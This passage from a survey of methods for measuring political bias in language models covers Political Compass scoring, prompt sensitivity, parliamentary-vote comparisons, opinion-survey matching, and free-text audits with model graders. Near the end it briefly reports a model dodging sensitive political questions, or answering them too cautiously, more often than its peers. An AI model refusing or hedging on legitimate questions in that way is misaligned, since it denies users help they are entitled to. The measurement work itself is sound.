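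Debevc and colleagues deal with this by reversing the options in some presentations, the labels in others, and sometimes both. With the options reversed, the same habit produces "strongly agree" every time, which is an equally large error in the opposite direction, so the errors average to zero. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used a simpler version of this safeguard. The researchers asked each question in agree-first and disagree-first order, averaged the two sets of probabilities, and submitted the most likely answers to the official website. The GPT model they tested still scored as firmly left-libertarian.

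Reversing the order of the options does not correct for a model's tendency to agree, or to disagree, regardless of where that option is listed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, and two of them voted "no" on 83 to 94 per cent, whichever political side the proposal came from. The Political Compass would record such a tendency as a position on its social axis.

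#### Separating two kinds of variation

A measured score can vary because the model is unsure of its answer or because the prompt has changed. Debevc and colleagues separate the two with a standard identity from probability theory. If *C* is the score and *s* is the presentation, then

Var(*C*) = average over *s* of Var(*C* | *s*) + variance over *s* of E(*C* | *s*).

The first term is answer uncertainty, which is how much the score would vary if the tester sampled answers repeatedly with the same prompt. The second is prompt sensitivity, which is how much the expected score varies across prompts. Suppose a model has an expected score of −2 under one wording and −4 under another, and its score has a variance of 1 under each. Answer uncertainty is 1. Prompt sensitivity is also 1, because each expected score lies one point from their mean of −3. The total variance is 2, and a tester who used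 only one wording would miss half of it.

Testers often set the temperature to zero to get a stable result. In these experiments, a low temperature reduced answer uncertainty but increased prompt sensitivity, and for the larger models the total of the two stayed roughly the same. Prompt sensitivity can grow because a small change in wording can flip the most likely answer when two answers are nearly tied. If a model gives one extreme answer a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, with the rest on the opposite extreme, the probability-weighted score of an average economic item moves by about 0.02 points. If the tester records only the most likely answer, the score moves by 1.11 points. Röttger and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so near-ties may account for some of the contradictions they found.

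### What Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 scored

The larger models in both families scored left of centre and libertarian on average across all the presentations. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had an economic score of −2.73.

Besides the averages, the researchers examined the model's most likely answer to each proposition. They calculated how often it was left-leaning on economic items and libertarian on social items. Two of the four options lie on each side, so a model that ignores the content would score 0.50. For the social axis, they corrected for the uneven 31–12 split. They also calculated how often the model chose one of the two "strongly" options, which would also be 0.50 by chance.

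| Model (billions of adjustable numbers) | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian | "Strongly" options on economic items |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemma 3 (1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 (4) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 (8) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 (14) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
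| Qwen 3 (32) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Agreement with the libertarian-left direction rises with model size in both families, from 0.50 to about 0.70. The largest Gemma model's share of 0.71 means that, on average, about 13 of its 18 economic answers point left and five point right, so its answers lean left but do not amount to a consistent ideology.

Language was one of the largest influences on the scores, often shifting them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The size of the shift did not depend on how much text was available in a language. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German did. Debevc and colleagues doubt that a model takes on the politics of the country whose language the user writes in. When they assigned the models political roles, the roles shifted together by a fraction of a point and kept roughly the same positions relative to one another in every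 language. Differences in translation could produce this pattern. To test whether models adopt a country's politics, researchers would have to vary the country separately from the language.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* also reports significant differences between languages. It tests seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of every statement, and finds that larger models are further towards the libertarian left.

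### Why a small model near zero is not a centrist

The smallest Gemma model scores close to (0, 0), as a perfect moderate would, despite giving mostly strong answers. When no role was assigned, it chose a "strongly" option on 79 per cent of economic items and 78 per cent of social ones, more than any other model in the study. Those strong answers pointed left exactly as often as right, even when the researchers assigned the model a political role. The most likely explanation is that its answers depended on labels and positions in the list, and that the averaging removed the effect of both.

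A centrist would produce a different pattern of answers from a random respondent, even if both scored zero. When the researchers told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, its share of "strongly" options on economic items fell from 61 to 21 per cent. Looking at how extreme the answers are, as well as their direction, is therefore enough to tell the two apart.

Larger models score further to the left, but this may be partly because they respond to the propositions consistently enough for a lean to appear. Rozado faced the same difficulty with five base models. They did not show the chat models' lean to the left, but 42 per cent of their replies were unusable, and Rozado calls the result inconclusive. When extra reasoning moves a score towards zero, the responses also need to be checked for consistency.

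### Commercial models and the meaning of the social axis

Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 are fairly small compared with the models behind the main commercial assistants. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models available in late 2025, including several of the leading commercial ones. Each model took the Political Compass test ten times, and 25 of the 26 scored in the libertarian-left quadrant.

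| Model | Economic score | Social score | Spread over ten runs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | 0.32 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −4.6 | −5.5 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | 1.02 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | 0.48 |

The spread is small for most models, and differences between models account for roughly 90 per cent or more of the variance in the scores. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that political positions are stable traits of the models. However, all ten runs used the same English prompt, which restricted replies to a code for one of the four options and told the model that the test was "NOT about your personal beliefs". The runs therefore measure answer uncertainty but not prompt sensitivity. Claude 4 Sonnet's spread of 0.07 shows that it gives nearly the same answers to the same prompt, but a paraphrase might still change them.

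More usefully, the study compares the Political Compass with SapplyValues, a questionnaire that scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. Across the models, the Political Compass social score had almost no correlation with the authority score (0.05) but correlated fairly strongly with progressivism (−0.64). A model with a very "libertarian" score may therefore give progressive answers on culture without expressing particular distrust of state power. The two tests' economic scores correlated only moderately (0.55). Grok 4 was the only one of the 26 models to score slightly left of centre on the Political Compass but right of centre on SapplyValues.

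### How unrelated training can shift a score

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested which features of a test setup change the scores by more than chance. They used four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and the ten prompt wordings from Röttger and colleagues. Temperature and the other sampling settings made almost no difference to the average scores. Prompt wording had a strong effect on the economic score and a less consistent one on the social score.

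The researchers then trained each model a little further on eight collections of text, four political and four neutral, and gave the test again. This produced 2,693 completed tests. The scores shifted after most of the training runs, and it hardly mattered whether the text was political. Llama 3's social score changed significantly in all four comparisons after neutral text, and in three of the four after political text.

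Kamal and colleagues point out that people do not revise their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and they question whether the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Human answers also depend somewhat on wording, as Röttger and colleagues note, but much less than models' answers do. Training a reasoning model on mathematics and code could likewise shift its score, so a difference between its score and a chat model's need not come from the reasoning before each answer.

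### A checklist for running or judging a test

1. State the test, the date, the exact model version and the scoring method, whether that is the official website or a reconstruction. Describe the result as a position on that test, not as a distance from the average voter.

2. Report how many replies contained no valid answer and what happened to them. Testers can ask again, leave a gap or fill in a random option. Three missing economic answers can change the score by more than three points, depending on how the tester fills them.

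3. Run the test with and without the instruction to choose. If a model picks an option only under pressure, say so next to the score.

4. Present the options in both orders and vary the labels. Then count how often the model agrees overall. If it agrees or disagrees with nearly everything, its social score mostly reflects that habit.

5. Use at least ten wordings and publish the range as well as the average. If a study used a single wording, a difference of two or three points between models is weak evidence, since paraphrasing alone moved two older models that far.

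6. Do not accept repetition as a substitute for rewording. Ten runs of one prompt can agree almost perfectly and still give a different result from ten runs of another, particularly at a low temperature.

7. Test in the languages that the model's users write in, and avoid reading a shift of half a point between languages as a cultural difference.

8. Look at the individual answers. The share pointing in each direction and the share of "strongly" options will show whether a score near zero comes from mild answers, strong answers that cancel out, or answers unrelated to the questions.

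9. If another model matches written replies to the options, check a sample by hand. Rozado agreed with the automatic matching on 93 per cent of a sample from chat models but only 56 per cent of a sample from base models.

10. Repeat the measurement with a second questionnaire, preferably one that separates culture from authority.

11. Keep the conclusion as narrow as the test. "This model leaned left when forced to choose in English, under these ten wordings" is a claim that the data can support. Few users ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire, so a claim about what they will encounter needs a test built on the kinds of request they actually make.

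## Comparing a model with voters, parties and legislators

Researchers can find out which party a model resembles by giving it decisions that politicians or voters have also faced and counting how often the answers match. A Dutch or Norwegian reader could not learn this from a score of −4 on the Political Compass. The comparison is based on real people's choices rather than a test author's idea of left and right, although someone still has to choose which people and decisions to include.

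### Voting on real motions

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on motions from three national parliaments. A motion is a formal proposal in which a member asks for government action or states a view. Chen and colleagues set out to include every motion put to a vote in a given period, whereas orientation tests contain a few dozen statements that their authors chose.

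| Parliament | Period | Motions | Parties | Models agreed most with | Models agreed least with |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Party for Freedom, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | Left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

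The researchers kept only the operative clauses of each motion, which set out the proposed action, because the preamble usually contains arguments for the proposal and could sway the model. They instructed the model to vote and to reply only "for" or "against". For Spain, where members may abstain, they also allowed "abstain". They then compared the model's vote on each motion with each party's.

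Eight general models were tested on votes from all three parliaments: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A model built for Norwegian was tested only on votes from Norway's parliament, and one built for Spanish only on votes from Spain's. All ten models' votes were closer to those of left-wing parties than to those of conservative and far-right parties.

This ranking hardly changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, for example by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose" or by reversing the order of the two options. The small models switched some votes, and the GPT models switched very few. A few switched votes matter much less among thousands of motions than among the 18 economic items of the Political Compass. But the models are old and mostly small, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

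### Putting models and parties on one map

To draw a map, Chen and colleagues used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10. One axis covers economics, from left to right. The other runs from green, alternative and libertarian views to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. The method has four steps:

1. List how each party voted on every motion, with 1 for "for", −1 for "against" and 0 for an abstention.
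2. Fit a formula that predicts the party's expert ratings from its votes. In effect, each motion gets a weight on each axis, and a party's position is a constant plus the weighted sum of its votes.
3. Check the formula by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its ratings from the others. The votes accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the ratings.
4. Enter the model's votes into the same formula.

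With thousands of motions and at most 15 parties, countless sets of weights would fit the ratings perfectly. The researchers therefore used partial least squares, which first condenses the votes into a few patterns chosen to vary together with the ratings.

In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis and 5 to 6 on the cultural axis. The progressive parties score about 1 to 2 on the cultural axis, so the models were closer to the Christian Democrats than to those parties. In Norway the models were further left, close to Labour and the parties to its left. In Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre. Chen and colleagues summarise the models as economically centre-left and culturally progressive, but the Dutch cultural scores are around the middle of the scale.

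Models agree most with left-wing parties but still come out near the centre, because they also side with right-wing parties on some motions. Suppose a left-wing party at 2 and a right-wing party at 8 disagree on every motion, and all motions have equal weight. A model that sides with the left-wing party on 60 per cent of motions and the right-wing party on the rest lands at 4.4. A model that votes at random lands at about 5, so a central position need not reflect moderate views, as with the smallest Gemma model on the Political Compass.

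### Models that vote for almost everything

A model that votes for nearly every proposal can also appear to agree with a particular party. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) asked models to vote on 47 proposals without assigning them a political role. Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B each voted for all but four, even though they wrote out reasoning first. Their votes most closely matched those of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats and the liberal Renew group. A program that always voted "for" would have produced nearly the same result, although the paper treats the match as consistent with earlier findings of a left-of-centre lean.

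The size of the effect depends on how often each party votes "for". If a left-wing party supports 80 of 100 motions and a right-wing party supports 40, a model that always votes "for" agrees with the left-wing party 80 per cent of the time and the right-wing party 40 per cent. Parties in government may also reject opposition motions for tactical reasons, which further lowers their agreement with such a model.

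Chen and colleagues note that some of their models strongly favour one of the two answers, but they do not compare the models with an imaginary legislator who always votes "for". Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the models' agreement with the left is political. The baseline also matters for studying reasoning, because if a model votes "for" less often when it reasons at length, its agreement with every party will change even if its politics do not.

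The researchers also measured the certainty of each vote by dividing the probability of the likelier answer by the combined probability of "for" and "against". The score is 0.5 when both answers are equally likely and 1 for complete certainty. The GPT models usually scored close to 1. Chen and colleagues interpret this as strong and stable ideological commitment, but a model that votes "for" on everything can score just as high.

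### Crediting a motion to another party

Another of their experiments largely avoids this difficulty, because it compares a model with itself. The researchers kept the text of a motion the same but told the model that it came from a particular party, and repeated this for every party in the parliament. They counted a vote "for" as 1 and a vote "against" as 0, then computed

index for party *x* = average of (vote with party *x* named − vote with no party named) × 100%.

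Suppose a model votes on 1,000 motions. When the prompt names a party, 80 votes change from "for" to "against" and 20 change the other way. The index measures the net change, which is −6 per cent. It would also be −6 per cent if only 60 votes changed, all from "for" to "against".

Naming a conservative or far-right party reduced support in most models, most clearly in Llama 3 and the GPT models. In GPT-4o mini, the effect against right-wing parties was strong in all three countries. Increases in support were smaller and less consistent. Llama 2 became more favourable to nearly every Spanish party, while Mistral became less favourable to nearly every Norwegian one. The Norwegian-language model favoured motions from the Socialist Left but penalised those from the far-left Red Party and the Conservatives.

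Part of the difference between gains and losses may arise because support cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a model already votes for 95 per cent of motions, naming a party can raise its support by at most 5 points but can lower it by up to 95. This limit does not explain why right-wing parties lose more support than left-wing ones, so the experiment is better evidence of a slant than the agreement figures are.

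It is less clear whether this slant is unfair. Voters also use a party's name as a clue to what a vague proposal would mean in practice, and a model may have learned the same association from text. But a user who asks a model to assess a motion's content probably does not want the answer to depend on who proposed it.

### Comparing answers with survey respondents

Members of parliament usually vote with their party, so their voting records are only a rough guide to what the public thinks. A tester can instead give a model questions from an opinion poll and compare how often the model and the respondents chose each option. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known, using American polls.

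A common way to compare the two sets of answers is to calculate how many steps along the scale the average answer would have to move to turn one set into the other. Suppose a question has four ordered options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average | Distance from the public |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Public | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2.9 | – |
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
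| Model B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.7 |

Model B always gives the most popular answer, and its average nearly equals the public's. It is still further from the public than model A because its answers never vary. A large distance can therefore mean that a model's answers are too uniform rather than that they lean to one side. Testers who want to measure slant should also report the difference in averages.

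In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 models questions from the Pew Research Center and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They did not ask the models to play a role. Their score for polarised topics such as abortion and immigration combines the direction and consistency of the answers. Most models leaned centre-left or left, although the sample included models from Europe, China, the Middle East and the United States.

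Questions from American surveys measure how far a model's answers are from American opinion. For other countries, researchers often use the World Values Survey. The survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and translations into more than 50 languages, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

*Clash of Languages* (2026) used this survey to test whether a model's answers in a given language resemble the views of that language's speakers, across 11 models, 14 topics and 16 languages. On public transport, answers in one pair of languages differed by 1.2 units in the same direction in all 11 models, but on other topics the gap between those two languages shrank or reversed. The researchers detected no match with speakers' values. With only 16 languages, they could have missed a modest match,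 but the result fits the earlier doubts about whether a model takes on a country's politics along with its language.

Telling the model which country to answer for is a different test, because it measures how well the model can imitate Egyptians or Canadians, which it could do well whatever its own prior is. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) runs this test with four models, 101 questions and 13 countries, to see whether the answers move towards those of real respondents.

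### Do models share the politics of their makers?

Many models decline to answer survey questions that ask directly for an opinion. To avoid this, Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues asked 19 models about people instead. They took 3,991 politicians, activists and thinkers born after 1850 from a database of historical figures and asked about each one in the six official languages of the United Nations. Dolan (2026) describes the study, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

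The researchers first asked each model to describe a person, without mentioning politics or ratings. They then gave the description back to the same model and asked it to rate how positively the description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. For an exiled dissident, one model might begin with the person's human rights work and another with their criminal convictions. Both descriptions could be accurate, but their ratings would differ.

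To find out what the favoured figures had in common, the researchers labelled them with categories that political scientists use to analyse party programmes, such as "human rights" or "market regulation". Western models generally portrayed people associated with human rights and inclusion more positively. Chinese models favoured people associated with state stability and economic control, and were more critical of people China regards as dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries often favoured supporters of free markets.

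Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive and environmentalist figures, even though American users rated Google's models as close to neutral in 2025. xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalists. Alibaba's Qwen was more international in outlook than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. These differences could come from the companies as well as the countries, but the 19 models are spread over several regions, so there are few examples of either.

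An advantage of this method is that the first request resembles what users type. Its weakness is that the model rates its own description. A model that treats praise for a dissident as ordinary factual writing might rate a warm description as neutral. Having one or more independent graders score every description would separate the writing from the rating.

The ratings in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* show only that a model's slant tends to match where it was made, although the title could suggest that companies put their own views into the models on purpose. Text collections, local law and post-training could each produce that match without anyone intending it. De Bie told Dolan that the effects may be small in isolation but could matter given how many people will use these models, and that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved".

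### Forced to pick a candidate in the 2026 midterms

On 21 October 2026, the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. It asked them about each race three times through the API, the interface that software developers use. The prompt named the race but not the candidates, and the models could search the web. Convovo told them to name one person and not to hedge or simply describe both sides. *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), describes the method and results using Convovo's public data.

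| Answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

News reports gave the result as 97 per cent Democrats for GPT and 92 per cent Republicans for Grok, but these percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. As shares of all answers, the figures are 75 and 66 per cent.

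Even so, the two models clearly favoured opposite parties. If they had backed incumbents or likely winners, each would have chosen a mix of Democrats and Republicans. The percentages are much weaker evidence of how strong the preference is. A voter who considers Democrats only slightly better could still vote for one in every race, and the ban on hedging removes answers in which a model might have called the choice close. GPT's 97 per cent therefore mainly measures how consistently it picks one side when it has to.

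Web search makes the cause of a model's slant harder to identify. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) explain in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to get current information about a race from pages it finds. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content deals with OpenAI. *US-Zwischenwahlen*, in the German science magazine Spektrum, attributes the slant to the choice of sources and topics.

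The sources could have pushed each model towards a party, but a model might also have searched for material to support a choice it was already likely to make. Grok also does not always depend on conservative outlets. When Miyazaki and Thompson traced what five models read to answer voters' questions about Senate races, they found that Grok used the *New York Times* heavily.

Convovo also ran a version with search turned off and the candidates' names and parties listed in the prompt. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because both conditions changed at once, it is unclear which one made Grok refuse. 林 also reports that each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written and could not read or remove. If these contained instructions, they may have affected the answers.

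OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that API tests do not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. Convovo's own results support this, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. The API results still matter, though, because other companies build products on the API and their users may never see ChatGPT's safeguards.

In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races used real accounts to ask ChatGPT election questions in the last days before the vote. A typical question named the user's main concern, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for, without forbidding a hedged answer. Model graders found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to such questions.

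Each participant asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This small shift would not appear in an API test that starts every conversation without any history. The Algorithms+Elections Project traced the shift to what the answers emphasised, and found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited.

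## Auditing answers written in the model's own words

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics get a few paragraphs in reply, and any slant lies in what those paragraphs include, stress or leave out. A free-text audit tries to measure this slant. The auditor writes a set of political requests, collects the model's answers, and has people or a model grader score them against written rules. The model doesn't have to pick from a list of options, which removes one weakness of questionnaires. But the result depends on the choice of requests, any instructions about length or style, and the grader. Changing any one of these can shift the result by ten percentage points or more.

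### OpenAI's five wordings per topic

In October 2025 OpenAI described how it tests the models behind ChatGPT for political slant. It took 100 topics from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes such as parenting. For each topic it wrote five questions, about 500 in all, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one, with three calmer versions in between. In the charged liberal question on the Mexican border, the user complains of "racist border militarization" and says that children are dying as they seek asylum. The neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative question, the user says that the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

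The grader looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other when the user did not ask for one side
- refusing a political question without a good reason

GPT-5, with thinking switched on, grades the answers. It lists the problems it finds under each heading, scores each heading, and gives the answer a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. To check the grader, OpenAI's staff wrote reference answers that were meant to be objective, but even these score above zero. The worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors.

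The score has no sign, so it measures something closer to extremity than to direction. A model that supports liberals and conservatives alike could score the same as one that leans left throughout. OpenAI does report that charged liberal questions pulled the answers further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did, which is one clue to direction. The models may be more likely to go along with an angry liberal, but the liberal questions may also be more provocative. The five questions are not mirror images of each other. In the questions about the border, the calm liberal version asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the calm conservative version asks about the biggest costs of an open border.

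OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often answers to political questions, such as those about abortion, are slanted. If one answer in a thousand were political and one in ten of those were slanted, the overall rate would be 0.01 per cent.

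Stray and colleagues criticise such company tests for being proprietary and opaque and for considering only the American liberal–conservative divide. The criticism of opacity applies to OpenAI's test, because the company has published only sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions. It applies less to Anthropic's test, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, which other researchers have since reused.

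### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic compares a model's answers to pairs of opposed requests, such as one for help with a healthcare argument from a Democratic point of view and one for the same help from a Republican point of view. The version of this test published in November 2025 contains 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine task types, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about what research supports a position. US agencies may now ask vendors for results from tests of this kind.

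The grader reads both answers together and decides whether the model helped the first side more, the second side more, or both equally. The grading instructions, which *Clash of Languages* reprints in slightly adapted form, allow the two answers to differ in content. The grader compares arguments on persuasiveness and strength of evidence, fiction on originality, and explanations on completeness, clarity and accuracy. Declining both requests counts as equal treatment.

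Anthropic reports two further measures. "Opposing perspectives" is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side, for example in a sentence beginning "however", and "refusals" is the share in which the model declines to help. The first published comparison gave these results:

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals | Set-up |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – | Lowest thinking setting, no system prompt |
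| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero | Thinking on, xAI's system prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Thinking off, Anthropic's system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Thinking off, Anthropic's system prompt |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – | Low reasoning, no system prompt |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Meta's system prompt |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. It also warns that the set-ups differ and that a system prompt can noticeably change even-handedness. Its later figures show by how much. Anthropic (2026) tested two newer models both through the developer interface, with no added instructions, and with the system prompt that it uses on claude.ai, which directs the model to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints:

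| Model and setting | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 5, developer interface | 86.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with system prompt | 95.7% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, developer interface | 97.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with system prompt | 99.0% | 60.2% |

The system prompt raised Sonnet 5's even-handedness by 9.5 points. In the 2025 comparison, the Claude models ran with a system prompt and beat GPT-5, which ran without one, by only five or six points, so that comparison cannot show which company's model was more even-handed under equal conditions. The prompt's effect also means that a business building on the developer interface may give its users a less even-handed model than the one on claude.ai, although the difference has shrunk to about one point for Sonnet 5.5. With scores at 99 per cent, the test can measure almost no further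 improvement.

#### Equal help and equal caution

A model can look even-handed while being equally unhelpful to both sides, so Sonnet 5.5's high score does not mean that it answers political questions well. A separate Anthropic test of about 4,100 simulated sessions found that the model dodged sensitive political and social questions, or answered them too cautiously, slightly more often than most of the company's recent models.

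*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, deals with this by grading rhetoric and helpfulness separately. The researchers pair subjects with similar roles on opposite political sides, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and ask the model to argue for and against each. One grader compares the two answers for uneven framing, and another scores how helpful each answer is. A model that hedges everything does well only on framing, while one that eagerly adopts whatever stance the user suggests does well only on helpfulness.

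GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent for consistent framing and 76.3 per cent for helpfulness. When asked to attack a religion, for example, it wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best scores of the commercial models, at 47.4 and 87.6 per cent. These scores look poor beside Anthropic's, but this grader checks for 38 rhetorical techniques, so it has many more ways to find a difference. The paired subjects also differ in more than their politics, so some contrast between a page on Obama and a page on Reagan is accurate.

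### How far to trust a model grader

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main grader and checked its reliability by having other models grade some of the same pairs of answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92 per cent. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other on 85 per cent.

Models were therefore more consistent than people, but consistent graders can share a mistake, particularly if they learned from similar text. The percentages also depend on how many pairs pass. *Clash of Languages* applied Anthropic's instructions to news articles, editorials and reports by 11 models in 16 languages. On 2,419 pairs of texts, Gemini 3 Flash judged 85.9 per cent even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini judged 97.2 per cent even-handed. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on

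0.859 × 0.972 + 0.141 × 0.028 = 0.84,

or 84 per cent of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond this level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It was 0.28 for these two graders, who agreed on about 88 per cent of pairs but mostly disagreed about which pairs were uneven. Anthropic's 92 per cent is uncorrected, like the 88 per cent, so it may overstate how well the graders agree about failures.

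A researcher checked 12 pairs that Gemini had failed and GPT-5.4 mini had passed, and sided with Gemini on 11. In some of them, the tested model had listed the arguments one user wanted and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4 mini passed these pairs because both answers contained plenty of text. Anthropic noticed similar leniency when GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts and sometimes passed a pair in which one answer contained little more than a statement that the issue was complex. The gap between GPT-5's and Claude's grades was widest for Llama 4, so part of that model's poor result comes from Claude applying the rules more strictly.

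#### When the maker is also the examiner

Both companies used their own models to grade their own models, and such graders could favour their own side. *Clash of Languages* checks for this by comparing each grader's verdicts on its own texts with the average verdict of the other two graders on the same texts. Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own texts as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the others did. The gap was under half a point for both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated two rivals above Anthropic's own models, which is some evidence against strong favouritism there.

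A less visible problem is that a company can train a model towards the definition of fairness it tests. OpenAI says it built its evaluation both to test and to train its models. Anthropic rewards Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could tell whether it is liberal or conservative. This isn't dishonest, but a rising score then partly reflects how well the model has learned its maker's definition, and outsiders who define fairness differently may see less improvement.

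#### Checking graders against people

Three studies from 2026 compared model graders with human readers on political text. In *Framing the Narrative*, three people and three models rated the stance of 200 free-text answers. The average correlation was 0.77 between pairs of people and 0.79 between pairs of models. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* compared the average rating of three models with that of three people on 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.626. This was a hard test, because the researchers picked the answers from the condition in which the models agreed least.

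*Poli-Bias* (2026), which covers international conflicts, compared a Claude grader with two people on 50 pairs of answers. Half of the pairs were chosen because they had caused the most disagreement, and the other half were a random sample. Across all 50, the two people agreed well with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.75, while Claude's agreement with them was about 0.50. On the random half, the two people reached 0.81 and Claude 0.69. A model grader can thus come close to human judgement on typical answers but do much worse on borderline ones, which may be where two settings of the same model differ.

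Graders also rank answers more reliably than they score them. When two graders scored the same pairs in *Poli-Bias*, their agreement was 0.89 if the researchers ignored one grader's tendency to give higher scores, and 0.74 if they counted it. In *Clash of Languages*, the graders disagreed about how many pairs were uneven but agreed that the results were worst on gender, immigration and climate change. The model usually gave more help to the user who supported a policy than to the one who opposed it. Comparisons of a model with and without extended reasoning are therefore more reliable when the same grader scores both conditions, and the difference between the scores is more trustworthy than either score.

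### A worked example: the *Washington Post* test

The *Washington Post* test of June 2026 shows how much an audit's result can depend on its design. The newspaper asked six models 30 political questions. Its system prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, banned the first person and any mention of the prompt, and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The newspaper then labelled each answer as containing only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both.

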